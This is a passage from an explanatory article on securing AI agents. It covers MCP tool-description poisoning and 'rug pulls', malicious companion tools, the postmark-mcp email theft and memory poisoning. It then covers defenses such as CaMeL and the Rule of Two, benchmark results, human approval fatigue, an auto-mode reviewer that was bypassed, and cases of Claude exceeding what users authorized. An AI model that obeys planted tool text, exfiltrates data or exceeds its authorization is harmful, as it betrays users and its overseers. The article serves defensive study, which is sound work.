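Testing the refund assistant with its tools switched on shows only how it behaves with that day's versions of the tools. That was good enough while developers wrote most of the tools themselves, but since late 2024 many developers have connected their applications to tools that other companies run and can change at any time. Many applications also keep memories between conversations, so a test that starts with an empty memory can miss problems that appear later.

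### One protocol instead of many connectors

Before MCP, a connector between a language model and an outside service usually worked with only one application or framework. LangChain's connectors, for example, were of little use to a chat program built without LangChain. If 10 applications each needed to reach 20 services, developers might have to write 200 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each service has to support it only once, for a total of 30 implementations.

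Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* gives the effort that custom connectors required as the reason. Anthropic also published ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other systems. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's computer or on a supplier's machines.

By July 2026, the main MCP software kits had almost half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard. Automated builds inflate such counts, as they do LangChain's, but Anthropic's competitors also use MCP. Google, Microsoft and Amazon endorsed the July version, and one of the protocol's core maintainers works at OpenAI.

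### Where a stranger's text gets in

Suppose the lamp shop connects its refund assistant to a parcel company's MCP server, so that the assistant can check what happened to the cracked lamp on the way. One exchange looks roughly like this:

```
tools = ask(server, "tools/list")
context = shop's instructions + tools + email    # <== names and descriptions
output = call_model(context)
if output contains a tool call:
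    reply = ask(server, "tools/call", output)
    context = context + output + reply           # <== a result or an error
    output = call_model(context)
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies these messages. The application requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and arguments. The rest works like any other tool call, except that the harness sends the lamp's tracking number to the parcel company's server, whose code looks up the delivery.

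The parcel company's text reaches the model at both marked lines. At the first, the model receives descriptions that the shop's developer may never have read, next to the shop's own instructions. At the second, it receives the result, which may include text from someone else, such as a note typed by the courier.

If the call fails, the server returns an error message instead of a result. The specification recommends passing such messages to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. An error message might explain that a date has to be in the future, but a malicious server could write one that instructs the model to do something harmful.

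A server can also request more information partway through a call. Its text then goes to the user, who may not realize that the question comes from the parcel company and not the shop.

Under the specification, a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and the application should show the user what it is about to send. The document classes these as recommendations rather than requirements, so an application can follow the protocol and still run every call without asking.

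### Instructions in a tool's description

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed what could go wrong at the first marked line. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a server with a tool for adding two numbers, which researchers wrote and connected to Cursor, a popular coding assistant. The tool's description also contained instructions to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents along in an extra argument. Cursor's agent read the files, including a key for logging in to other machines, and sent them to the server with the numbers.

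Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog showed only a short summary, and even the expanded view left out the key. A programmer who checked the tool's code would have seen it add two numbers, as it was supposed to. The attack was in the accompanying text, which looks like documentation.

In a second test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trustworthy one that could send email and another that again offered only an addition tool. The addition tool's description included a made-up technical rule about the email tool. Cursor's agent then sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user had named someone else. The attack didn't require the addition tool to run.

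Inspecting the email server would not have revealed the attack, because its code and description were both fine. The agent's log listed only the trusted tool, and the wrong address appeared only in the arguments. Invariant Labs, which sells protection against such attacks, showed that they could work in Cursor at the time but gave no success rates, so it is unclear how often they would work.

### A tool that changes after approval

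Some applications ask users to approve a server's tools when they install it. MCP lets the server change its list of tools afterwards, which is useful if the parcel company adds one for booking collections. But a supplier could also get a harmless description approved and then replace it, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull". The model would then receive a description that the user hadn't inspected.

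The description an agent reads may not be in the tool's source code. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Liao and Cui (2025) built a LangChain tool that offered to tidy up addresses for searches on Yelp, a site that lists local businesses. Agents usually ignored it. But when the program started, the tool could fetch a new description from a remote server. This description contained an instruction to use the tool before every Yelp search, and agents followed it. Someone who read only the published code would have seen only the original description.

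### Tools that interfere with each other

A careful reader could still recognize these attacks by reading the final text in the context. Li and colleagues also designed malicious tools that are harder to recognize because they offer help the model has good reason to accept.

One LangChain tool finds financial news about a company using its stock-market symbol, not its name. Li and colleagues added a tool for converting names into symbols. GPT-4o used it even though it could already supply the common symbols itself. Such a tool can record what the user is asking about or return the wrong symbol. In one test run, a malicious tool replaced Netflix's symbol with Nike's, which could be an expensive mistake for an agent that trades shares.

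Other malicious tools were presented as ways to explain error messages, check database queries or detect prompt injection. One, presented as a way to check whether an address was correct, also requested the user's current location, supposedly to compare the two.

Li and colleagues wrote a program that used GPT-4o to create malicious companions for 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, meant to run just before or just after the real tool. The program tested each arrangement five times. It got agents to run a malicious companion alongside 50 of the 66 tools, collected data connected with 48 of them, and corrupted the inputs or results of 45.

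A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack worked once in five attempts, so a single attempt would succeed less often than these figures suggest. But when the malicious tool was meant to run first, more than half of the vulnerable LangChain tools were hijacked in every attempt. The researchers installed the malicious tools themselves, so the results show what can happen after a developer adds one bad tool and don't measure how many bad tools are in circulation.

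Checking the tools individually would not have helped much. The news tool worked correctly, and the tool that converted names could work correctly most of the time and return false answers only for certain companies. The rule for choosing those companies could be stored on the attacker's server. Pushy language isn't a reliable warning sign either, since Li and colleagues found commands such as "ALWAYS USE THIS" in the descriptions of popular, legitimate tools.

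They then repeated the attacks on ten of the tools with four existing defenses. Malicious tools were still used in 57 to 79 percent of attempts, depending on the defense and the order of the tools, compared with 73 to 78 percent without a defense. One defense searched tool results for hidden instructions, but the malicious tools returned only plausible data. Another used a model to remove unnecessary tools. It removed many of the malicious tools but sometimes the real one too, and a small change to a malicious tool's description could get around it.

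Better models may not solve this. Li and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning were usually more susceptible, because they understood how the two tools fitted together.

A supplier might also exploit a model's preferences simply to take business from a competitor. When Li and colleagues offered the Qwen2.5 model a choice between Google Search and a search tool whose description promised fast responses, the model chose the second tool for all 30 test questions.

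### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 the security company Koi found a malicious MCP server, which The Hacker News (2025) reported as the first outside a laboratory. Somebody had copied the code of the MCP server for Postmark, a service that sends email for businesses, and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a site from which programmers install JavaScript packages.

According to Koi, the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an address at another of the developer's projects. Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm.

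When the model requested an email to a customer, the server added a hidden recipient and returned a success message, so the model had no way to detect the theft. Comparing the code with the previous version would have revealed the change, but comparing the tool's descriptions would not, since the description didn't have to change. Koi says its software flagged the new version because its behavior had changed.

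The Postmark-MCP package seems to have turned malicious two days after its first upload, though Koi warned that a tool can be legitimate for months before this happens. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. The 15 earlier versions made the package look more established than it was. Someone who inspected the code on September 16 would probably have found nothing wrong with it, though they might have noticed that Postmark hadn't published the package.

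The damage is hard to estimate because nobody seems to know how many downloads of the package led to real use. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Paubox, an email company, puts the total at 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm.

OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed the package as malicious on September 26. The developer deleted it from npm after Koi contacted him, but this did not affect copies already installed.

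### A false note in memory

If an application has a memory, a successful attack can affect conversations long afterwards. Suppose the refund assistant keeps notes about sellers to avoid looking up the same facts repeatedly. On Monday it opens the product page where a seller has hidden the sentence blaming buyers for all cracks. The model summarizes the page, and the harness saves the summary as a note.

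On Thursday another customer writes about a cracked lamp from the same seller. The application finds Monday's note and adds it to the context, and the model refuses the refund, this time without opening the product page. The false claim now appears among the shop's own records, so the model has even less basis for rejecting it.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the basic effect of memory poisoning in 2023, when their test assistant read its own notes after a reset and resumed an attack. Researchers are still finding new versions. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that separate teams published four attacks on agents, including memory poisoning, within about ten days in July 2026.

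For such an attack to work, the application has to save the false note, retrieve it in a later conversation, and pass it to a model that acts on it. Suppose the application saves the note 80 percent of the time, retrieves it in half of the relevant conversations, and the model acts on it in half of those. The chance of harm in any one later conversation is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20 percent.

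But the note stays in memory. If there are ten relevant conversations, and the last two steps succeed or fail independently in each, the chance that at least one customer is wrongly refused is

0.8 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰) ≈ 0.75, or about 75 percent.

These probabilities are invented, but they show why testing a single later conversation can understate the risk. Tests that clear the memory between attempts miss this effect. Li and colleagues restarted their test agents from a clean state after every attempt, so their figures don't include corrupted results that an agent might have saved and reused.

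How far the harm spreads also depends on who shares the memory. If the assistant keeps separate notes for each customer, a false claim in one customer's email can affect only her own later conversations. Notes about sellers are more dangerous because the assistant uses them in conversations with every customer.

### Why deleting the original doesn't help

Monday's note stays in the shop's memory even if the seller removes the hidden sentence from the product page. The shop can delete the note, but by then the assistant may have used it to create other records. It may have saved Thursday's refusal as an example of how to handle cracks, or combined the note with correct facts in a longer summary. A checkpoint of an unfinished case may also contain the note. These records may not repeat the seller's exact words, so a search for the original sentence could miss them.

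The shop could restore the assistant's memory from a copy made before Monday, but it would lose everything useful saved since then. It would also have to review the refusals by hand, since restoring the memory wouldn't get any customers their money back.

Source labels make this easier. The harness can save each note with a record of where it came from, in this case the seller's product page, and which later entries relied on it. The shop could then find and remove everything that came from that page. It could also keep notes based on sellers' pages from influencing refunds at all.

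A label shows where a note came from but not whether it is true. The shop's own order record, for example, may contain a delivery note that a customer typed. Labels are also hard to preserve when a model combines several notes into one summary. The cautious solution is to give the summary the label of its least trusted source, but after a few months, most of the memory might carry a low-trust label.

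### Labels for tools

MCP has had labels for tools since March 2025. A supplier can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with the outside world. An application could use the "safe to repeat" label to decide whether to retry a failed refund, for example. If a tool has no labels, the application is supposed to assume the tool is destructive, unsafe to repeat, and in contact with the outside world.

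Suppliers write these labels themselves, so a dishonest supplier can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The specification therefore requires applications to distrust labels from any server they don't already trust. The labels are most useful between parties who know each other, such as two departments of one company.

In a March 2026 blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) pointed out a further limit: a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can use. A tool for searching email may be safe on its own, but not if the agent also reads strangers' web pages and can send data out. An application could mark the whole session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted text, and require approval for risky actions from then on.

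At the time, the project was considering five proposals for further labels, some of which would help applications do this. Such a system would also have to cover memory. Otherwise, Thursday's conversation would be treated as untainted even though it started with Monday's false note in it.

### Permissions, registries and pinned descriptions

MCP's authorization rules are designed to stop one supplier from using access meant for another. An application gets a token, a digital pass, for each protected server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it, and the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server to pass the application's token on to another service. If the parcel company's token leaked, a thief therefore couldn't use it at the payment company.

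The July 2026 version also requires applications to check, where possible, which login service has answered them. This protects against a malicious service that tries to get a pass issued by a legitimate one. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), this kind of attack is more common with MCP because one application typically connects to many servers.

These rules control access but not how a server uses that access. In the email test, the trusted server could have checked its token correctly and still sent the messages to the attacker. Willison says models are vulnerable to "confused deputy attacks", in which an attacker gets a program to misuse its legitimate authority. Users of postmark-mcp had likewise given it permission to send their email.

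Authorization is also optional, and the standard procedure doesn't apply to servers that run on the user's own computer. Applications start many of these servers by running a command from a configuration file, and a separate dispute concerns who should make those commands safe.

A registry can help people find out who published a server. Model Context Protocol (2025) opened a preview of one in September 2025, the same month as the postmark-mcp incident. Publishers must prove they control the name they use, for example through a GitHub account or an internet domain. This requirement might have shown users that postmark-mcp came from an individual, not Postmark.

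According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the registry leaves code scanning to others. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* describes the registry as "quite permissive" and limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. Maintainers can remove a malicious server after someone reports it, but, as with npm, removal doesn't uninstall existing copies.

Invariant Labs recommended pinning, where the application saves a digital fingerprint of each tool's description at approval and blocks the tool if the description changes. This would stop a rug pull, but not a description that was malicious from the start. It would also have missed the change in postmark-mcp, because that change was in the code.

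Users can also pin the version of a package, and anyone who had pinned an early version of postmark-mcp would have avoided the theft. But users who pin a version also miss security fixes until they update. They can't pin the code of a server that runs on the supplier's own machines.

### Scanners

Scanners automate some of this inspection. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents one that checks an agent's Python code and its MCP configuration. The scanner can also connect to a running server and read the tool descriptions without using the tools. It can examine several servers together to look for one that tries to interfere with another, and it can compare a configuration with an earlier version.

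On a test set of 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners found 10 and 11, with no false alarms. Zhang and colleagues built the test set themselves, and only three of its 22 samples covered attacks through MCP suppliers. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the scanner would detect the kind of helpful companion that Li and colleagues designed, whose description may contain nothing obviously wrong.

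A scanner that only reads code also can't determine whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in practice. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared Agent Audit with their own system, which runs the agent and tries to trigger each suspected flaw. On Langflow, an application for building agents, their system confirmed 11 flaws, while Agent Audit produced none that they could confirm.

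Running the agent takes longer, about 40 minutes on average for each of five coding agents that Lv and colleagues tested. It also requires the agent's source code and a safe place to run it. The lamp shop could test its own assistant this way, but it couldn't inspect the parcel company's server and would have to repeat the test whenever the parcel company changed something.

### Who maintains the protocol

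Anthropic no longer controls MCP alone. The November 2025 version of the standard came with formal governance rules and working groups, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The protocol has since moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. *MCP Is Growing Up* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) presents the July version as a step towards making MCP easier to run and understand.

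Shared control makes it less likely that one model provider will change the standard to suit its own products. Features are also now guaranteed to remain for at least twelve months after the decision to retire them, which the Agentic AI Foundation expects to make planning easier for companies. Many developers will welcome this after years of framework updates that broke their programs. But the delay also keeps older methods in use, including a way of registering applications with login services that the project has already replaced.

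The foundation maintains the standard but does not oversee the thousands of servers that use it. A supplier can follow every technical rule and still write a misleading tool description. The specification recommends that applications show users which tools the model can use, but each application's developer decides whether users see the full descriptions before approving the tools.

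## 2025 to 2026: limiting what an agent can do after it is misled

Inspecting tools and labelling memory make an attack less likely, but an agent that serves the public still has to read what strangers write. Many early defenses tried to recognize malicious text, either by training the model to ignore it or by adding a filter. Vendors advertised filters that caught 95 percent of attacks, a rate that Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, called a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying, and at least one of 20 independent attempts would probably get past such a filter.

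Some designers began to assume that an attack would eventually succeed and limited what the agent could do afterwards. Research had paid less attention to this. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found almost four about attacks for every one about defenses. Fewer than 5 percent covered flaws at the point where an agent acts, such as tool misuse or escape from a sandbox.

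### Any two of three

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, planted text can get it to send the private data to an attacker. If any one is missing, the theft fails. For example, an agent that reads customers' emails and the shop's accounts but can't send anything has no way to pass the accounts to a stranger, though it may still write a misleading summary.

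An agent that can open a web page or display an image from another site can send out stolen data by putting it in the address it requests, even without an email tool. Willison still thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove without making the agent much less useful.

His condition covers only the theft of data. An agent with no private data could still delete files or make payments. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on his idea and broadens it. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

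- A: it processes untrusted input.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

The refund agent has all three, since it reads strangers' emails, looks up orders and pays out money. Meta would allow this only with supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check. The shop could also drop one property:

| Pair | Meta's example | What the lamp shop could build |
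|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that asks before it books or pays | An assistant that reads emails and orders, with a clerk who approves every refund and reply |
| A and C | A web research assistant in a sandbox, with little private data | An assistant that answers general questions but can't see orders |
| B and C | An internal coding agent that reads only material from trusted authors | An assistant that pays refunds from a list typed by the clerks |

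Meta defines a new session as one that starts with a fresh context. If the assistant has a memory, the shop would also have to treat any note derived from a seller's page as untrusted input.

Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. The rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or a misleading answer, and a user may approve a harmful action without reading it.

### Patterns that restrict the agent

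Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from a stricter principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so each of their six patterns makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

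The strictest design is the action selector. The model matches a request to an action on a fixed list and never sees the action's result. A furniture shop's chatbot might send a customer a link to her last order or direct her to the password settings. An injected instruction can at worst make the model select the wrong action from the list, but the chatbot can't handle a request its developer didn't foresee.

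With plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to her boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send the email. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents. Code-then-execute replaces the list with a program, which can include loops and conditions.

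An agent with a fixed plan may still be able to do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that tidies a user's files and commits to using only the commands for finding and moving them. An injection could get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

One recommended pattern for large sets of documents is map-reduce, named after a method for processing large amounts of data. It uses a separate model call for each document and tightly restricts the answer. If the task is to collect invoices, each call returns only yes or no. A malicious file can still be counted as an invoice, but its author could have achieved that by writing a fake one.

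It is a special case of the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model with no tools reads the text, and its answer is stored in a variable. The privileged model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents.

Context minimization addresses attacks by the application's own users. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to give him a huge discount. The model turns his request into a database search, and the harness deletes his message from the context, so the model writes the quote from the search results alone.

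### Fixing the plan and tracking the data

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") in 2025. It combines code-then-execute with the dual LLM pattern and adds labels to the data.

Suppose a clerk asks an assistant to send the details of order 4471 to the returns address in the seller's latest email. The planning model reads only the clerk's request and writes a program like this:

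```
message = read_latest_email("seller")
address = quarantined_model("find the returns address", message)
details = look_up_order("4471")
send_email(address, details)        # CaMeL checks its policy here
```

CaMeL's interpreter then runs the program and stores the results. If the seller's email contains an instruction to issue a refund, CaMeL doesn't issue one, because the program has no refund step. But the email could still cause the quarantined model to return an attacker's address, and the program would then send the customer's details there.

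The labels deal with this by recording where each value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before a tool call, a policy inspects the labels and allows or blocks the call. The policy is an ordinary Python function. In this example, the address comes from the seller's email, and the label on the order details might permit only the customer and the shop's staff to read them. The policy would then block the email to that address.

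It would also block the email if the address were genuine. A strict policy stops a lot of legitimate work, though the shop could loosen it or have someone approve each exception.

### Security and finished tasks on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark measures both sides of this trade-off. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (an office, a workplace chat, a bank and a travel service) and 35 goals for attackers, who plant instructions in the text that tools return.

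*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL, in its original evaluation, eliminated nearly all attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Other researchers have since tested it again and found a larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version on all four settings. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with and without CaMeL's policies, and compared CaMeL with their own agent, Randori. Their results below are for GPT-5.2, and the CaMeL figures count only the attacked runs that finished.

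| System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, all settings (SecureClaw's test) | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| CaMeL without policies, banking | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| CaMeL with policies, banking | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Randori, banking | 2 of 432 | 36 of 48 (75%) |

The fixed plan blocks many attacks even without policies. In 97 of the 144 task-and-attack combinations in the banking tests, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a program for the user's task. The labels matter mainly in the other 47, where the program already contains an action such as a payment and the attacker tries to change its details. Turning on the policies stopped all the attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks, because many tasks legitimately use untrusted data.

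SecureClaw's own system completed 59 of the 97 tasks. It kept the usual loop of tool calls, which may justify tolerating a few attacks in some applications, though a bank would probably judge this differently from a travel site.

Randori lets the planning model specify in advance which untrusted data a program may use for a sensitive action. It also tests the program with simulated tools before running it with real ones. Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Without this advance permission, both the attack and the task fail.

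Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labels. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and CaMeL never labels the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is not low. Randori runs in a language for which they have computer-checked proofs that labels follow the data in such cases.

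Systems with several agents have another weakness. If one agent copies text from a web page into its request to a second agent, the second agent treats the whole request as trusted instructions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), using a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Averaged across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent of the time when each agent used it separately. The rate fell to zero when the agents had to send instructions and data through separate channels.

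Results for individual models varied widely around the average. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The planning model has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen, and stronger models seem to be better at this.

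### Later versions of CaMeL

CaMeL normally detects a forbidden step only when the program reaches it, perhaps after an hour of work. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it runs. It can enforce a rule about order, such as no payment before a clerk's approval, by searching every path through the program for a violation. If it finds one, it describes that path to the planning model, which can then repair the program.

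Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo tasks. They kept up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models that could look at the screen freely.

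An attacker can't add a branch to such a program but may be able to choose which existing branch runs. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice could get the agent to click on it because the program includes a step for closing cookie notices. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, which limits an agent to approved operations within a website. It can't yet check the meaning of free text in a valid request, or actions in programs that don't communicate through the channels it monitors.

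### The refund assistant, redesigned

The lamp shop doesn't need CaMeL. Most of its refund requests follow the same path, so a developer can write the program once. Customers now log in and send their complaints through the shop's website, because anyone can forge the sender's address on an email.

A model without tools reads the complaint and fills in two fields, an order number and a reason from a short list. The shop's code does the rest:

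```
form = call_model(instructions + complaint)     # no tools
order = find_order(form.order_number)
if (order belongs to the logged-in customer
        and form.reason is "damaged" or "never arrived"
        and the shop has not refunded this order before
        and order.price <= 50
        and automatic_refunds_in_last_24_hours + order.price <= 500):
    refund order.price to the card that paid for it
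else:
    ask_clerk(order, complaint)
```

If the model writes anything else in a field, the code discards the form and sends the complaint to the clerk. The shop replies to customers with a standard message rather than one written by the model, so nobody can trick the assistant into promising a free chandelier.

The ownership check has to be in code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, point out that this kind of weakness usually comes from an ordinary program that trusts the attacker's choice when the model passes it on, rather than from the model itself. If the refund function accepted any order number from the model, a customer could get it to act on someone else's order. Here the code compares the order with the customer's login, which the model can't change.

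The most an attacker can take through automatic refunds in any 24 hours is

10 × $50 = $500.

With only the old limit of $50 per refund, 1,000 false claims could have cost the shop $50,000. The attacker also needs real orders to claim against, and each refund goes back to the card used for the order, so the attacker's profit is the goods they keep.

This figure depends on details of the code. If the daily total reset at midnight, an attacker could take $500 just before and another $500 just after. If the program handled two complaints at once, both might read a total of $450 and each pay $50, for a total of $550. The code should reserve the money before it pays. Someone also needs to look at the totals, because $500 a day comes to $15,000 over 30 days.

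A customer can still get the model to fill in "damaged" by falsely reporting that a lamp arrived cracked. Someone who has stolen a customer's password will still pass the ownership check. A prompt injection can make the model choose "damaged" when the customer has only changed her mind, but it no longer gets her anything she couldn't get by lying.

The seller who hid instructions on his product page gets nothing either, because the assistant no longer opens product pages, keeps no notes about sellers, and can't refuse a refund. An attacker could use up the day's $500 and leave honest customers waiting for the clerk. The customer with two broken lamps, whom the agent might have helped at once, now has to wait too.

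### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

A coding agent has to run commands, so its developer can't restrict it to a form with two fields and needs other ways to limit the damage. A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses those commands can reach. It works even if the model is completely fooled, provided that the sandbox contains nothing valuable and no permitted route leads out.

That condition is hard to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. In January 2026, researchers showed that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, could leak files through an address on its list of permitted sites. Willison describes this case in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*.

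Willison was more positive about Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released for ChatGPT in June 2026. It limits the network requests that could carry data out, using fixed rules instead of another model's judgment. A malicious page can still distort ChatGPT's answer. He also took the feature's existence as a sign that the default settings don't give robust protection against someone determined to steal data.

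Anthropic applies a similar rule to Claude's tool for opening web pages, which accepts only addresses that the user typed or a search returned. The tool also used to accept links found on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 a researcher showed that this exception could reveal a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic removed it.

Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do with the systems it reaches. This follows the security principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job requires. OpenAI advises companies to use authorization controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. For coding agents, Willison recommends credentials for test systems with strict spending limits, so that a thief would gain little from stealing them.

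The lamp shop could give its refund program a payment key that can refund existing purchases but can't send money to new accounts. If the payment service can also enforce the $500 daily limit, a mistake in the shop's own code won't remove it. But the key would still allow an undeserved refund on an existing purchase, so the shop still needs the clerk.

### How carefully people approve

The best figures on human approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 percent of the agent's permission requests. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

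A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

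The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone working on their own code. Anthropic also used the results to promote a product that asks fewer questions. Still, a drop from 17 to 5 percent is hard to explain without some loss of attention. Users were much more critical when Claude presented a whole plan, rejecting 39 percent of them. They may have disagreed with more of the plans, but a plan also gives people more to judge than one command does.

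Many users avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has another model review the agent's riskier actions. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return, so neither can mislead it into approving an action. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the testers' study. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorized, an earlier version missed 17 percent, often because it inferred too much from something the user had said. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans in August, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

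Defenses tested only against fixed attacks look stronger than they are. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts got past auto mode, but weeks later Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported that an outside researcher had gotten past it.

These figures are a reason for the lamp shop to send its clerk fewer requests. Suppose 70 customers a day each ask for a $38 refund and all pass the other checks. The $500 daily limit covers 13 of them and leaves 57 for the clerk. If the clerk tires as Anthropic's testers did, the last few requests will get very little scrutiny. Raising the limit to $1,000 would leave the clerk 44 requests, but it would also double what an attacker could take without the clerk's approval.

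The clerk can also make expensive mistakes. If an attacker sends 20 false claims for $200 lamps and the clerk approves them all, the shop loses $4,000, so it needs a separate daily limit on approved refunds. The clerk's screen should show the price, delivery record and past refunds straight from the shop's database, next to the customer's words, because a summary from the model might repeat the attacker's false claims.

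## 2025 to 2026: security flaws in the frameworks themselves

The refund assistant's limits all depend on ordinary software. Code adds up the day's refunds, a checkpoint stores the case while the clerk decides, and a loop runs the tools. If that software has a flaw, an attacker may get around the limits without misleading the model.

Researchers were slow to look for security flaws in the frameworks. Only three of the 85 papers that Hossain and colleagues reviewed dealt with the security of code execution. The best-known framework flaws of 2023 were in components designed to run generated code, components that many developers could do without. But nearly every agent saves conversations, reads files or passes tool calls from a model to a function.

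In Claroty's podcast interview *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal says his team at the security company Check Point chose these parts because a flaw in a framework could affect every agent that used it, whatever tools the agent had. He says earlier attacks had either manipulated a model into misbehaving or abused one badly made tool.

Much of what his team found involved deserialization, in which a program rebuilds an object from saved text or bytes. This is dangerous when an outsider can write the saved data and so choose what the program builds. The team also found SQL injection, in which an outsider's text becomes part of a database command.

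### Data that came back as an object

LangChain saves its own objects as dictionaries (sets of names and values) and marks each one with the name "lc". When it loads saved data, it turns every marked dictionary back into an object and leaves the rest unchanged. Until December 2025, the saving functions did nothing to distinguish outside data that contained the same mark, so a dictionary saved as plain data could be loaded as a LangChain object.

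The security company Cyata (2025) reported this flaw, CVE-2025-68664, in langchain-core, the package on which the rest of LangChain depends. The outside data would most often arrive in a model's reply, which has fields for extra information as well as its text. A prompt injection can influence what goes into those fields, and LangChain saved and reloaded them during routine work such as logging, streaming and keeping a conversation's history. LangChain's advisory lists 12 ways this could happen.

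In the refund assistant, a customer's email might get the model to put a marked dictionary into one of these fields. The draft reply could look normal, and the harm would come only when the application reloaded the conversation.

LangChain loaded only classes on an approved list, most of them harmless. But Cyata found one that sends a web request as soon as a program creates an instance of it, and the saved data can specify the address. The loader could also fill in values from the server's environment variables, where applications often keep passwords and access keys, and this feature was on by default. An attacker could combine the two to send a key to their own server without seeing the model's replies.

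Cyata found no way to run arbitrary code through the loader alone. The application also had to use the rebuilt object in a particular way afterwards. Even so, OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10.

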